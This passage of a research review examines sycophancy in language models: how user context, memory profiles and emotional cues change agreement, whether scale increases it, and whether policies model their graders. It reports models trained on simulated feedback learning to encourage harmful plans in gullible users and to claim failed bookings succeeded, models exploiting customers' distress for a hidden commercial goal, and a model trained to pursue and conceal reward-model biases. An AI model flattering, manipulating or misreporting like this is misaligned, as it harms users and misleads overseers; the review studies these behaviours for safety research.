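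GPT 5.1's rate of sycophancy did not change significantly with either kind of user context, but this result depends on the comparison. Unrelated text lowered the rate, so the average across participants was about 11 points higher with a person's own conversation than with unrelated text of the same length. In a second regression that pooled all the contexts, memory profiles significantly raised the rate, by about 6 points.

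Memory profiles had by far the largest effects, with increases of 33 points in Claude and 45 in Gemini. A profile describes a person much more compactly than two weeks of queries, so this could be an effect of knowing the user better. But unlike the raw conversation, the profile came with an instruction to base the reply on the user's personality traits. Jain and colleagues suspect that instructions to personalise may matter more than what the model knows. They didn't try the same instruction with a false or empty profile, which would have separated the two explanations.

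The accuracy of a model's description of someone's personality didn't help explain social sycophancy either. In the two models whose descriptions participants had scored, each one-step increase in accuracy was associated with at most about 2 percentage points more sycophancy, and none of these estimates was significant after correction for multiple tests. However, most of the descriptions were fairly accurate, so there were few inaccurate ones to compare them with.

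The benchmark's verdicts are also open to dispute. In one scenario, a person keeps finding a friend's hair in the friend's cooking and embarrasses the friend by suggesting a hairnet. An answer that the person did nothing wrong may reflect a different judgment from the forum's rather than sycophancy. Such disagreements affect the rates in the table's first column more than they affect the changes, since the scenarios are the same throughout.

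### Wrong and irrelevant information about the user

Later experiments with invented users repeat some of these results at a larger scale. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement for a particular persona. Placing the matching persona's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation with either the same persona or a different one also raised it. A conversation with a different persona would give the model a false picture of the user, so the increase doesn't require an accurate one. Long analytical text with no persona in it slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, whereas unrelated text had raised social sycophancy in three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested.

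Kelley and Riedl (2026) distinguish warmth from deference in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models the same prompts with and without a short description of the user, generated from random traits such as age, education, intelligence and agreeableness. Another model then judged which reply showed more of a given quality, so a score of 50% would mean the description made no difference.

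A personalised reply can sound more sycophantic than a generic one without conceding more to the user. On requests for personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. The models apparently used the user's traits to offer a different diagnosis. On forum posts whose writers were in the wrong, personalised replies were again warmer and more hedged, but assigned blame in the same way as generic ones.

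The result in debates was the opposite. The model first defended a position, such as that biofuels are sustainable, and the user then said they strongly agreed or disagreed. The personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, which was a peer in debates and an adviser in the other task. But the task and the measure also changed, so their design can't show that the role caused the difference.

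In a control with one model, Qwen3 235B, adding neutral text before the user's disagreement had no effect, but adding demographic details alone made the reply more open in 84% of comparisons. Someone's age and employment status reveal very little about their view of biofuels, and the user had already stated that view. The model seems to have become more accommodating because it was replying to a specific person, not because it understood that person's opinion better.

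One result does suggest that models respond to what they infer about a user's wishes. Replies were more open to personas rated as likely to prefer validation than to others. The personas were random combinations of traits, not real people, so there was no true preference for the models to get right or wrong.

In ten-round debates, giving Qwen3 a description of its opponent didn't make it abandon its position more often. It did so significantly more often when the opponent included invented personal experiences in every rebuttal. This may be deference to a person, but personal experience is also a kind of evidence, so a model has some reason to consider it.

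Emotional information has a more consistent effect. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) presented forum posts to seven models in two ways, as a stranger's account to comment on and as a message from the user (*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*). When a model had judged the stranger to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgement from the user in 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46% (Llama-3.3-70B) of cases. Part of this gap may arise because the prompt asked for a comment only when the post was presented as a stranger's.

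The next comparison avoids that problem, because the user's message stayed the same and only a statement about their recent mood changed. Telling the models that the user had been lonely raised the rate of withheld criticism by a further 13 percentage points on average, and distress raised it by 10. A user's loneliness has no bearing on whether they behaved badly last week, though it may be a good reason to criticise them gently. Joy raised the rate by 8 points, so a large part of the effect doesn't depend on the user being vulnerable. Li and colleagues had no control in which the models learned a neutral fact about the user, and Kelley and Riedl's results suggest that such a fact might also have had an effect.

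*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that called for an objective answer. The system prompt listed things the model supposedly remembered about the user, including relevant beliefs. The median model failed on 97% of the sycophancy questions. This isn't an estimate of how often memory causes sycophancy in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions on which models reliably failed. The result does show that such combinations exist for nearly every model tested, and that a user who asks a neutral question can get a slanted answer because of something they said months earlier.

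### Learning which users to please

None of these experiments changed the models' weights, so they can't show whether training on ratings teaches a model to use what it knows about a person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this by training models on feedback from simulated users.

Their main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, it replied to simulated users, and another language model rated the replies as those users might. An algorithm called KTO then reinforced the best-rated replies and discouraged the worst-rated. KTO is a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each reply, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

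In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and approved of replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to give such replies. In another, users asked political questions that revealed their leanings, and the model came to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. When a flight booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

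The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that only a minority still rewarded encouragement. In the text describing each user, these susceptible users came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that the policy also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't reveal that the susceptible users were gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

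A policy can behave this way only if it can tell users apart. Suppose that encouraging a susceptible user gains one point of reward and encouraging anyone else loses one. With 2% of users susceptible, a policy that can't distinguish them loses 0.96 points on average each time it encourages someone, so it should never do so. A policy that recognises a cue should encourage users who show it if more than half of them are susceptible, the same kind of threshold as in the toy model of ratings. If every susceptible user shows the cue, it pays to act on it only if fewer than about 2% of the other users show it too:

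0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 0.5.

This calculation supports the idea that knowledge of the user enables sycophancy, but it also shows a limit of the experiment. A language model wrote the users' descriptions to specification, so the cue separated the two groups almost perfectly. Real people who approve of harmful encouragement are probably harder to identify. A policy trained on real users' feedback would need a very reliable cue to single out such a small group, unless the reward for encouraging them was much larger than the penalty for encouraging others.

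The experiment is also limited by its simulated ratings. The researchers decided in advance what susceptible users would approve of, so the experiment shows what a policy learns if such users exist, but not how common they are. The result doesn't depend on one small model, because Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour from the simulated feedback.

Targeted sycophancy is hard to detect from average scores. When 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained policy scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved scores on such tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead began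 talking users out of the trip.

The policies' written reasoning was also unreliable. When asked to reason before replying, the policies nearly always justified encouraging a susceptible user by appealing to that user's well-being, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. A policy that has learned what earns approval may therefore describe its reply as what the user needs.

Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about them as individuals. The exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves, since their messages then reveal something about the person giving the rating.

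Models can also exploit what a user discloses without any such training, if given a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden commercial goal, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve of the models used a customer's distress or lack of money as an argument for the company's preferred option. Among the nine open models, saying that money was extremely tight raised the rate of such arguments by 10 percentage points more than saying that money was no problem. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever pursued the hidden goal. The replies served the company at the customer's expense, so this isn't sycophancy, but it shows that a model's goal can change how it uses what it knows about a person.

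### When the model wrongly assumes that people want comfort

So far, studies have found that better information about a user either increases sycophancy or has no clear effect. It should reduce sycophancy if, as Cheng and colleagues argue, models validate people too much partly because they overestimate how often people want validation from an AI.

The researchers elicited the models' assumptions in two ways. First, they asked a model for its three most likely accounts of the person behind a message. When someone asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o suggested frustration with exclusivity, a search for justification, and rebellion against norms. Second, they had the model score nine statements from 0 to 1, such as that the user wants emotional support, wants information, is right, or knows more about the situation than the model does.

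Human annotators found the accounts plausible, and rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's at 4.3 out of 5 on average. So the models seem to understand people in general, but allegedly misjudge what people want when they ask an AI a question.

To test for this, the researchers showed questions to two groups of crowdworkers. One group imagined asking an AI system each question and chose whether they would mainly expect information, reassurance or empathy. The other group judged which of these the asker was mainly seeking, as a measure of what people expect from one another. The table gives the share who chose reassurance or empathy over information.

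| Questions | Between people | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worded to seek validation indirectly | 94% | 58% |
| Forum posts asking "was I wrong?" | 68% | 54% |

Both differences were statistically significant. The models gave these questions an average score of more than 0.72 for validation-seeking. That score can't be compared directly with a percentage of people, so Cheng and colleagues also counted how often the models rated the assumptions linked to sycophancy above the others. The models did this more often than people expected comfort from an AI.

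The gap is real, but its meaning is less certain, partly because the two groups answered differently worded questions. One group reported what they would expect for themselves, and the other judged what someone else was seeking. People might also expect little comfort from an AI because they doubt it can provide any, yet still welcome it. The researchers acknowledge that stated expectations may differ from actual preferences. In both rows, more than half of the people still expected reassurance or empathy from the AI.

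The steering experiment tests whether the assumptions affect behaviour. For each of the nine assumptions, the researchers trained a probe to predict its score from the internal activations of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each probe defines a direction v along which the predicted score rises. While the model wrote its reply, they changed its internal state h to

h + αv,

where a positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. A model judge then rated the replies for social sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5.

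Strengthening the model's assumption that the user wanted validation or emotional support made its replies more validating, and weakening it made them less so. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help reduced validation. These changes had only a small effect on whether the model accepted a user's flawed premises, and little effect on factual sycophancy. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the replies more hedged, perhaps because the model became less willing to commit to an opinion.

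Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may partly capture correlated features of language. Steering also doesn't make the model's picture of the user more accurate, because a negative α weakens the assumption for everyone, including people who do want comfort. A direct test of accuracy would be to find out what each person wants, tell the model, and compare its reply with its default reply.

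Prompting a model to think about the user isn't a substitute for better information. When the researchers had models state their assumptions before replying, the replies could become more socially sycophantic. They also examined eight very long conversations between chatbots and six people who had developed AI-related delusions. When asked about successive parts of these conversations, GPT-4o and Gemini increasingly assumed that the user was seeking support, company or validation. Those assumptions may have been correct, but giving the user what they were seeking could still have harmed them.

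### Beliefs, wants and rewards

A model might tell a stranger that the hairnet request was fair but tactless. If the user is the person who made the request, the model could correctly infer that they believe they did nothing wrong, that they want a candid opinion, or that they will press thumbs-down if they get one. The user's belief only identifies which answer would agree with them. Their wish for candour is a reason to mention the tactlessness, and the likely thumbs-down is a reason to leave it out.

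| What the model gets right | Likely effect of greater accuracy | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the user believes | Enables closer matching, but gives no reason to match | Jain and colleagues on political views |
| What the user wants from the answer | Less validation of people who want information, and as much or more for people who want comfort | Cheng and colleagues on assumptions |
| What the user will reward | More sycophancy towards users who reward it, less towards those who don't | Williams and colleagues on simulated feedback |

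Knowing what users want removes only the sycophancy that comes from misreading them. Suppose the crowdworkers' answers reflect what users want, and a model now reassures everyone who asks one of the forum questions. If the model could tell exactly what each user wanted, it would stop reassuring the 46% who want information and keep reassuring the other 54%. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, so some of the remaining reassurance would still be sycophantic, even though the users wanted it.

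Training on ratings makes a policy better at predicting what people will reward. It corrects the policy's assumptions about what people want only as far as they reward what they say they want. Someone who asks for candour but rates criticism down teaches the policy to ignore the request. If the policy can also tell that person apart from other users by their profile or conversation, it can learn to flatter them while staying candid with everyone else.

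## Whether larger and more capable models are more sycophantic

Larger language models predict text better, and much of what people write depends on what they believe and want. If larger models also infer more about the person they are talking to, and training rewards agreement, sycophancy should rise with size. The first experiments found that it did, but most later ones, which tested a different kind of sycophancy, found that it fell.

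### The early trend

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's internal models of up to 52 billion parameters. The models gave opinions on politics, philosophy and language research after reading a prompt that revealed the user's views. Larger models agreed with the user more often, according to Wei, Huang and colleagues' summary of the results in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback did not reduce this agreement and sometimes increased it.

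Wei and colleagues then tested Google's PaLM models on the same three sets of questions. Scaling from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased agreement with the user by 19.8%, and scaling to 540 billion increased it by another 10.0%. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, raised it by 26.0% on average in the smallest model. When the prompt left out the user's views, the models were not especially likely to choose answers that matched those views.

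The researchers saw no obvious reason why size should have this effect, but they suggest in a footnote that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. If a user mentions being liberal, for example, the model has to infer which answer about taxes or the size of government a liberal would choose.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model can tell which of two options suits the user on a fraction r of questions, and goes along with the user on a fraction s of those. On the rest, its answer matches the user's view half of the time. Then

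rate of agreement = ½ + ½rs.

If s stays at 0.8 while r rises from 0.25 to 0.75, agreement rises from 60% to 80%. The larger model has the same tendency to please but succeeds more often. Users would still get more sycophantic answers, so this explanation supports the worry that better models of people increase sycophancy. Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could have by asking each model which option the user would prefer.

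They also tested whether models would agree with claims they could identify as false, using sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, every instruction-tuned PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of these sums. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, models of every size tended to agree too.

Even then, the trend did not hold for every model. Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 replication by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who put the language-research questions to OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. In preliminary tests, Wei and colleagues found no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard, which they suggested might be due to extra fine-tuning data or hidden instructions.

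### Resistance that grows with size

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In debates, the model had to defend an assigned position while the user repeatedly disagreed without giving reasons. In two other settings, the user's questions contained a stereotype or a false premise, which the user then defended. The scores below are roughly the number of turns before a model gave way.

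| Instruction-tuned model | Debate | Stereotypes | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |

Larger models resisted better in every column, but size made far more difference in debates. The debate prompt told the model to keep its position, so larger models may have done so for longer because they follow instructions better. On false premises, where resisting also meant being right, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen did hardly any better than the 14-billion one.

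Models trained to reason at length before answering also held out longer. DeepSeek-r1 held out for 2.72 turns on stereotypes and 3.21 on false premises, compared with 1.99 and 2.88 for DeepSeek-v3.

Hong and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) amplifies sycophancy. Their debate results support this mainly for small models. After the user's first objection, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model kept its position 71% of the time, and the tuned version only 15%. At 72 billion parameters, the figures were 89% for the base model and 100% for the tuned version. At 8 billion parameters, Llama's tuned version scored 45% and its base model 94%, but at 70 billion the two did almost equally well. On false premises, tuning helped all three Qwen models and hurt both Llamas.

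De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a similar reversal in a much larger comparison. They tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on questions that each model could answer. The prompt offered a true and a false option, and in most conditions someone endorsed the false one. An expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers, and a user's opinion flipped between 17% and 47%, depending on how sure the user claimed to be. When the user claimed to be a child or a professor but gave no opinion, fewer than 1% of answers changed.

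The researchers matched 23 base models with tuned versions of the same size. Tuning made 17 of them more robust against whichever kind of pressure affected each one most. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. De Marez and colleagues also measured firmness and push, though under other names, by comparing the smallest and largest models in each family. The table gives median changes in log odds, so the first two rows don't add up exactly to the third.

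| Change from smallest to largest model | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Push from a suggestion | +0.85 | −1.44 |
| Lead remaining after the suggestion | +2.19 | +9.55 |

Most of the extra resistance therefore comes from firmness, though larger tuned models were also somewhat harder to push. Larger base models were slightly easier to push, as one would expect if they understood the suggestion better or gave it more weight. But only some of the base models' answers became easier to shift, while others became harder. Models with more extreme scores also tend to shift more under the same pressure, so the 0.85 may not reflect greater deference.

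Yao and colleagues found that among base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were not much firmer than smaller ones. De Marez and colleagues included much smaller models, so the increase in firmness they found may come largely from the low end of their size range.

Results from the Qwen family show how easily a difference in training can be mistaken for an effect of size. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) measured how clearly five Qwen models' scores for "No" and "Yes" separated false premises from true ones.

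| Model | Qwen generation | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3.5 | 2.59 |
| 4B | 3.5 | 6.42 |
| 4B | 3 | 13.09 |
| 7B | 2.5 | 13.72 |
| 14B | 2.5 | 19.34 |

The larger model did better in both generations that have two sizes. However, the results of the two 4-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of two, more than those of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. The measure also improves when a model knows more facts, so it can't separate resistance from knowledge.

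### Results that don't fit

*Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) tested models on scientific questions and found that those that were more accurate before any pressure resisted it better. Size predicted resistance less reliably. For example, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was less sycophantic than one with 72 billion. De Marez and colleagues review earlier work with conflicting results. In one study, larger Llama-2 chat models were more easily influenced by explanations for a particular answer. In another, which covered thirty frontier models, larger models were more accurate but not more honest under pressure.

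Knowing more may not always make a model less sycophantic. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared each model's behavior across six languages. Models tended to show more "true sycophancy", meaning changes of answer that a lack of knowledge doesn't explain, in the languages in which they were more accurate. For Qwen on one benchmark, the rank correlation between accuracy and true sycophancy was 0.88. Six languages provide only weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because a model that reads a language well will also understand the user's suggestion better.

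The early and later experiments differ in at least two ways that could explain their opposite trends. The early ones mostly asked for opinions, which have no correct answer, and some required the model to infer which option the user would like. Most of the later ones asked about facts and stated the user's wrong answer in the prompt. Greater size helps a model know the facts, but even a small model can understand "I think the answer is B". Both trends could therefore be real. None of these experiments varies the two differences separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

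### Commercial models in 2026

Developers' reports also suggest that newer and more capable models can be less sycophantic. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was still less aligned overall than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models, but that judgement covers many behaviours and doesn't show how the models rank on sycophancy alone.

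In an experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 deferred to users far less than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it also deferred less to credible sources, so its resistance to users may partly reflect greater firmness in general.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the company's most aligned and as substantially better at understanding what users intend. So a model can become better at reading people without becoming worse behaved overall. However, the announcement's main example concerns whether the model exceeds the scope of a task, not whether it agrees with users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

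Such reports can't show how sycophancy changes with scale. Anthropic compares successive models, which differ in training as well as capability, and different companies' test scores aren't comparable. A model's ranking also depends on the benchmark, as Gemini's ranking did.

### Why size is a poor proxy

At least three things that affect sycophancy tend to change as developers build larger models. A larger model usually knows more and holds its answers more firmly, which reduces factual sycophancy. It may also read people better, which lets it match views they haven't stated. And developers may put more effort into correcting sycophancy in their flagship models, especially after users complain. Sycophancy could therefore fall with size even if reading people better increases it, or rise even if the model is no more inclined to please.

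Other experiments show that this inclination can change while a model's size stays the same. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fitted a model of human politeness to the replies of language models. The politeness model estimates how much a speaker values being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind. When told to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback, every model family put more weight on appearing kind and less on being informative. The sharpest change came when models could reason a little before replying, compared with not at all.

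Hong and colleagues found that reasoning models were better at resisting pressure from users, so reasoning seems to help a model pursue whatever goal its instructions or training favour. A model uses the extra reasoning to check the user's claim if that goal is accuracy, but it can become more sycophantic if the goal is to please someone.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, varied models' inclination to agree by having 13 small models play 275 characters. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with users' opinions significantly more often, with correlations of up to 0.87. The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much a character's agreeableness affected it. Without a character, the smallest model agreed every time, while the others agreed between 12% and 51% of the time with no obvious trend by size.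 A modest effect of size would be hard to detect, because the models ranged only from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters and came from many developers.

### A claim about inferring users' biases

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, larger models are more sycophantic because they reason better and so can infer and mirror the user's hidden biases more accurately. If a study had shown this, it would nearly settle this report's question. The survey attributes the finding to *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that asks models to choose between a principled and a sycophantic reply.

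*Beacon*'s main experiment does not test that explanation. Twelve models each judged 75 pairs of replies using written criteria that ranked critical reasoning above pleasant style. In one example, a manager asks whether to give a positive review to a colleague who did poor work during a divorce. The researchers did not measure how well the models inferred what this manager believed or wanted. The models were also judging replies for an evaluator, not writing to the manager, so the task gave them little incentive to please anyone.

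The results also don't show that sycophancy rises with size. Among the open models with usable results, the two smallest chose the principled reply least often, although Pandey and colleagues write in the abstract that the biases grow with model capacity.

| Open model | Parameters | Principled reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7B | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 88.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 93.3% |
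| Mixtral | 47B | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671B | 94.7% |

The difference between Llama and Mixtral is six choices out of 75 pairs. Three other models scored 16% or less. Pandey and colleagues attribute such low scores mainly to answers in the wrong format and exclude them from their interpretation, so these scores are weak evidence of extreme sycophancy in large systems. They write that larger or instruction-tuned models generally made fewer errors.

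These details come from a May 2026 revision, which is later than the survey, so an earlier version may have supported the claim better. As the paper stands, the survey's explanation is a plausible hypothesis rather than an experimental finding, much like the one in Wei and colleagues' footnote.

### Separating skill at reading people from size

The obvious test would compare models' sycophancy with their scores on theory-of-mind tests, but no published study seems to have done this across models. Shah and colleagues ran one of the closest experiments, but they measured the agreeableness of the characters that models played, not how well the models understood users.

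Such a correlation would be hard to interpret anyway. Theory-of-mind scores probably rise with general ability, so their effect would be hard to separate from those of knowledge, firmness and developers' efforts. With 13 independent models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and models from the same developer aren't independent. Standard theory-of-mind tests measure whether a model can infer what a character in a story believes, whereas sycophancy requires inferring what a particular user believes or will reward.

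Researchers could make a better comparison by training two versions of one base model, the first to predict people's opinions from their past conversations and the second on an equally large but unrelated task. The predictions should concern third parties, so that the first version doesn't learn to repeat the opinion of the user it is talking to. The researchers would then confirm that the first version predicts new users' views more accurately than the second, and that both give the same correct answers to factual questions with equal confidence.

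Next, they would train copies of both versions with two kinds of reward. One would favour agreement with the user, and the other would depend only on whether the answer was correct. Finally, they would measure all four copies, and the two versions before this training, on users whose views the prompt hints at but doesn't state. The comparison could have several outcomes:

- If the better predictor is more sycophantic even before training on rewards, skill at reading people is enough to increase sycophancy in a model that already tends to agree.
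- If it becomes more sycophantic only when the reward favours agreement, the skill matters because it helps the model earn that reward.
- If the two versions end up equally sycophantic under both rewards, the model's skill at reading people is probably not what limits its sycophancy.

Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the effect of this skill changes with scale. Jain and colleagues' study of students' conversations comes closest to this design, but they only observed differences in accuracy and did not train any models.

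## When the policy models the grader instead of the user

The rater in training, which researchers call the grader, is often a reward model, an AI judge or a program instead of the user. A policy that aimed to satisfy its grader would consider the user's opinion only as far as it affected the grader's score.

Cotra predicted that capable models would behave this way. Since 2025, researchers have tested this prediction by changing what models believe about their graders. Here, a model "believes" information if it acts as if the information were true.

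### Teaching a model what graders like

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models. They call a model "X-sycophantic" if it does whatever it believes some entity X prefers. X could be one person, users in general or, in this experiment, the reward models used in training. A reward-model sycophant does what it believes reward models score highly, even when it knows users wouldn't want it.

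The researchers invented 52 biases for fictional reward models. For example, these models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and score health advice lower if it tells the user to see a doctor. Haiku first learned about the biases from machine-written documents, such as blog posts, company memos and paper abstracts, that presented them as fact.

The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first by fine-tuning it on replies that exploited them, then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model with the same 47 biases. They filtered out fine-tuning examples in which any of the other five could have applied, and the simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting those five.

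Reading the documents hardly changed how often the model exploited the biases. Training on 47 of the biases made the model exploit those much more often, and it also began to exploit the other five. One of the five was reward models' supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Learning to put chocolate in recipes doesn't teach a model to write such verses unless it connects the two through what it has read about reward models.

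When a control run skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training, the model showed substantially less reward-model sycophancy, which supports this explanation. So knowing what graders liked had little effect until training rewarded the model for using that knowledge, and the rewards had less effect without it.

Marks and colleagues also tested biases that the model first saw in a prompt. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which described a bias, such as reward models giving higher scores to answers with code blocks even where they serve no purpose. The model then answered a question about a different article. When asked about a new solar panel, for example, it put the efficiency figures in a code block. To check that the model hadn't just become more suggestible, the researchers attributed similar preferences to four other groups, such as mathematicians and academic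 reviewers. The trained model followed the reward models' preferences more often than the other groups', while ordinary Haiku followed them all about equally often.

A reward-model sycophant and a policy that has only picked up habits from its ratings differ most clearly when they learn something new about the grader. The sycophant changes its behaviour, while the other policy keeps doing what scored well in training.

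The experiment shows that a belief about the rater can drive a policy's behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces such a policy. The researchers chose the objective, spelled out the biases in the documents and built a reward to match. Fine-tuning on examples wasn't strictly necessary, but it ensured that the model tried exploiting the biases during reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, a policy would have to work out its grader's faults from scores or from any pre-training text about reward models.

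Such a policy can also be hard to recognise from its replies. The researchers trained the model not to reveal its objective and asked four teams to explain its odd behaviour. The three teams with access to its training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained it to do each odd thing.

### A partial replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but replaced the later training with DPO. For each prompt they sampled several replies, counted how many of the biases each one exploited, and trained the model to prefer the replies that exploited the most to those that exploited the fewest. Llama also exploited the five biases left out of this training.

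Imitation alone did not have this effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the high-scoring replies, it exploited the rewarded biases more often but the other five less often than before. They suspect their filter missed some examples where the reply could have exploited one of those five but didn't, so the model learned to avoid it. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about whether imitation can teach a model to please graders.

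The replication was much weaker for biases introduced in the prompt. In Haiku, the extra influence that reward models had compared with the other groups grew by 11 percentage points during training. In Llama it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Llama extended its behaviour to other biases it had learned about in training, but there is little evidence that it would pursue whatever preference a grader has. Both the model and the training method differed from the original, so either could explain the weaker result.

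Sheshadri and colleagues also examined Llama's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them into features, many with a recognisable meaning. One feature was active when the model recommended an irrelevant film, quoted a country's population or added needless decimal places, and also when it read the documents about reward models. This suggests the behaviours share a mechanism. But in the original Llama the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers didn't test whether changing it would change the behaviour.

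### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

It is harder to test whether ordinary training makes models pursue their graders' approval. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that pursues approval behaves exactly like one that does what the developer intends. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research separate the two by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure "reward-seeking" by how far the model's behaviour follows those beliefs.

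Telling a model in the prompt what its grader prefers is unreliable, because the model may not believe the claim or may treat it as a test. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between the user's and the grader's preferences as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. This is another reason to be cautious about the experiment in which Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models who would read their answers and found that this made little difference.

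Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on invented documents, about 4,600 for each belief. The documents described what graders and other parties rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't copy behavior it had read about.

If a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in Python, and starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Changing only the model's belief about graders therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. After reading that EU law favoured comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

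To rule this out, the researchers gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. They then trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. For a feature f, such as comprehensions,

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't) − (rate of f when the preferences are swapped).

If the first copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that favours the other party. For most comparisons, the researchers used log odds instead of percentages, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

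The other parties were users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Besides comprehensions, the researchers tested single versus double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model can follow the grader without becoming less accurate.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The researchers think this version's training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. Still, the method is least well tested on sycophancy towards users, which is the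 kind people usually worry about.

### Which side the models took

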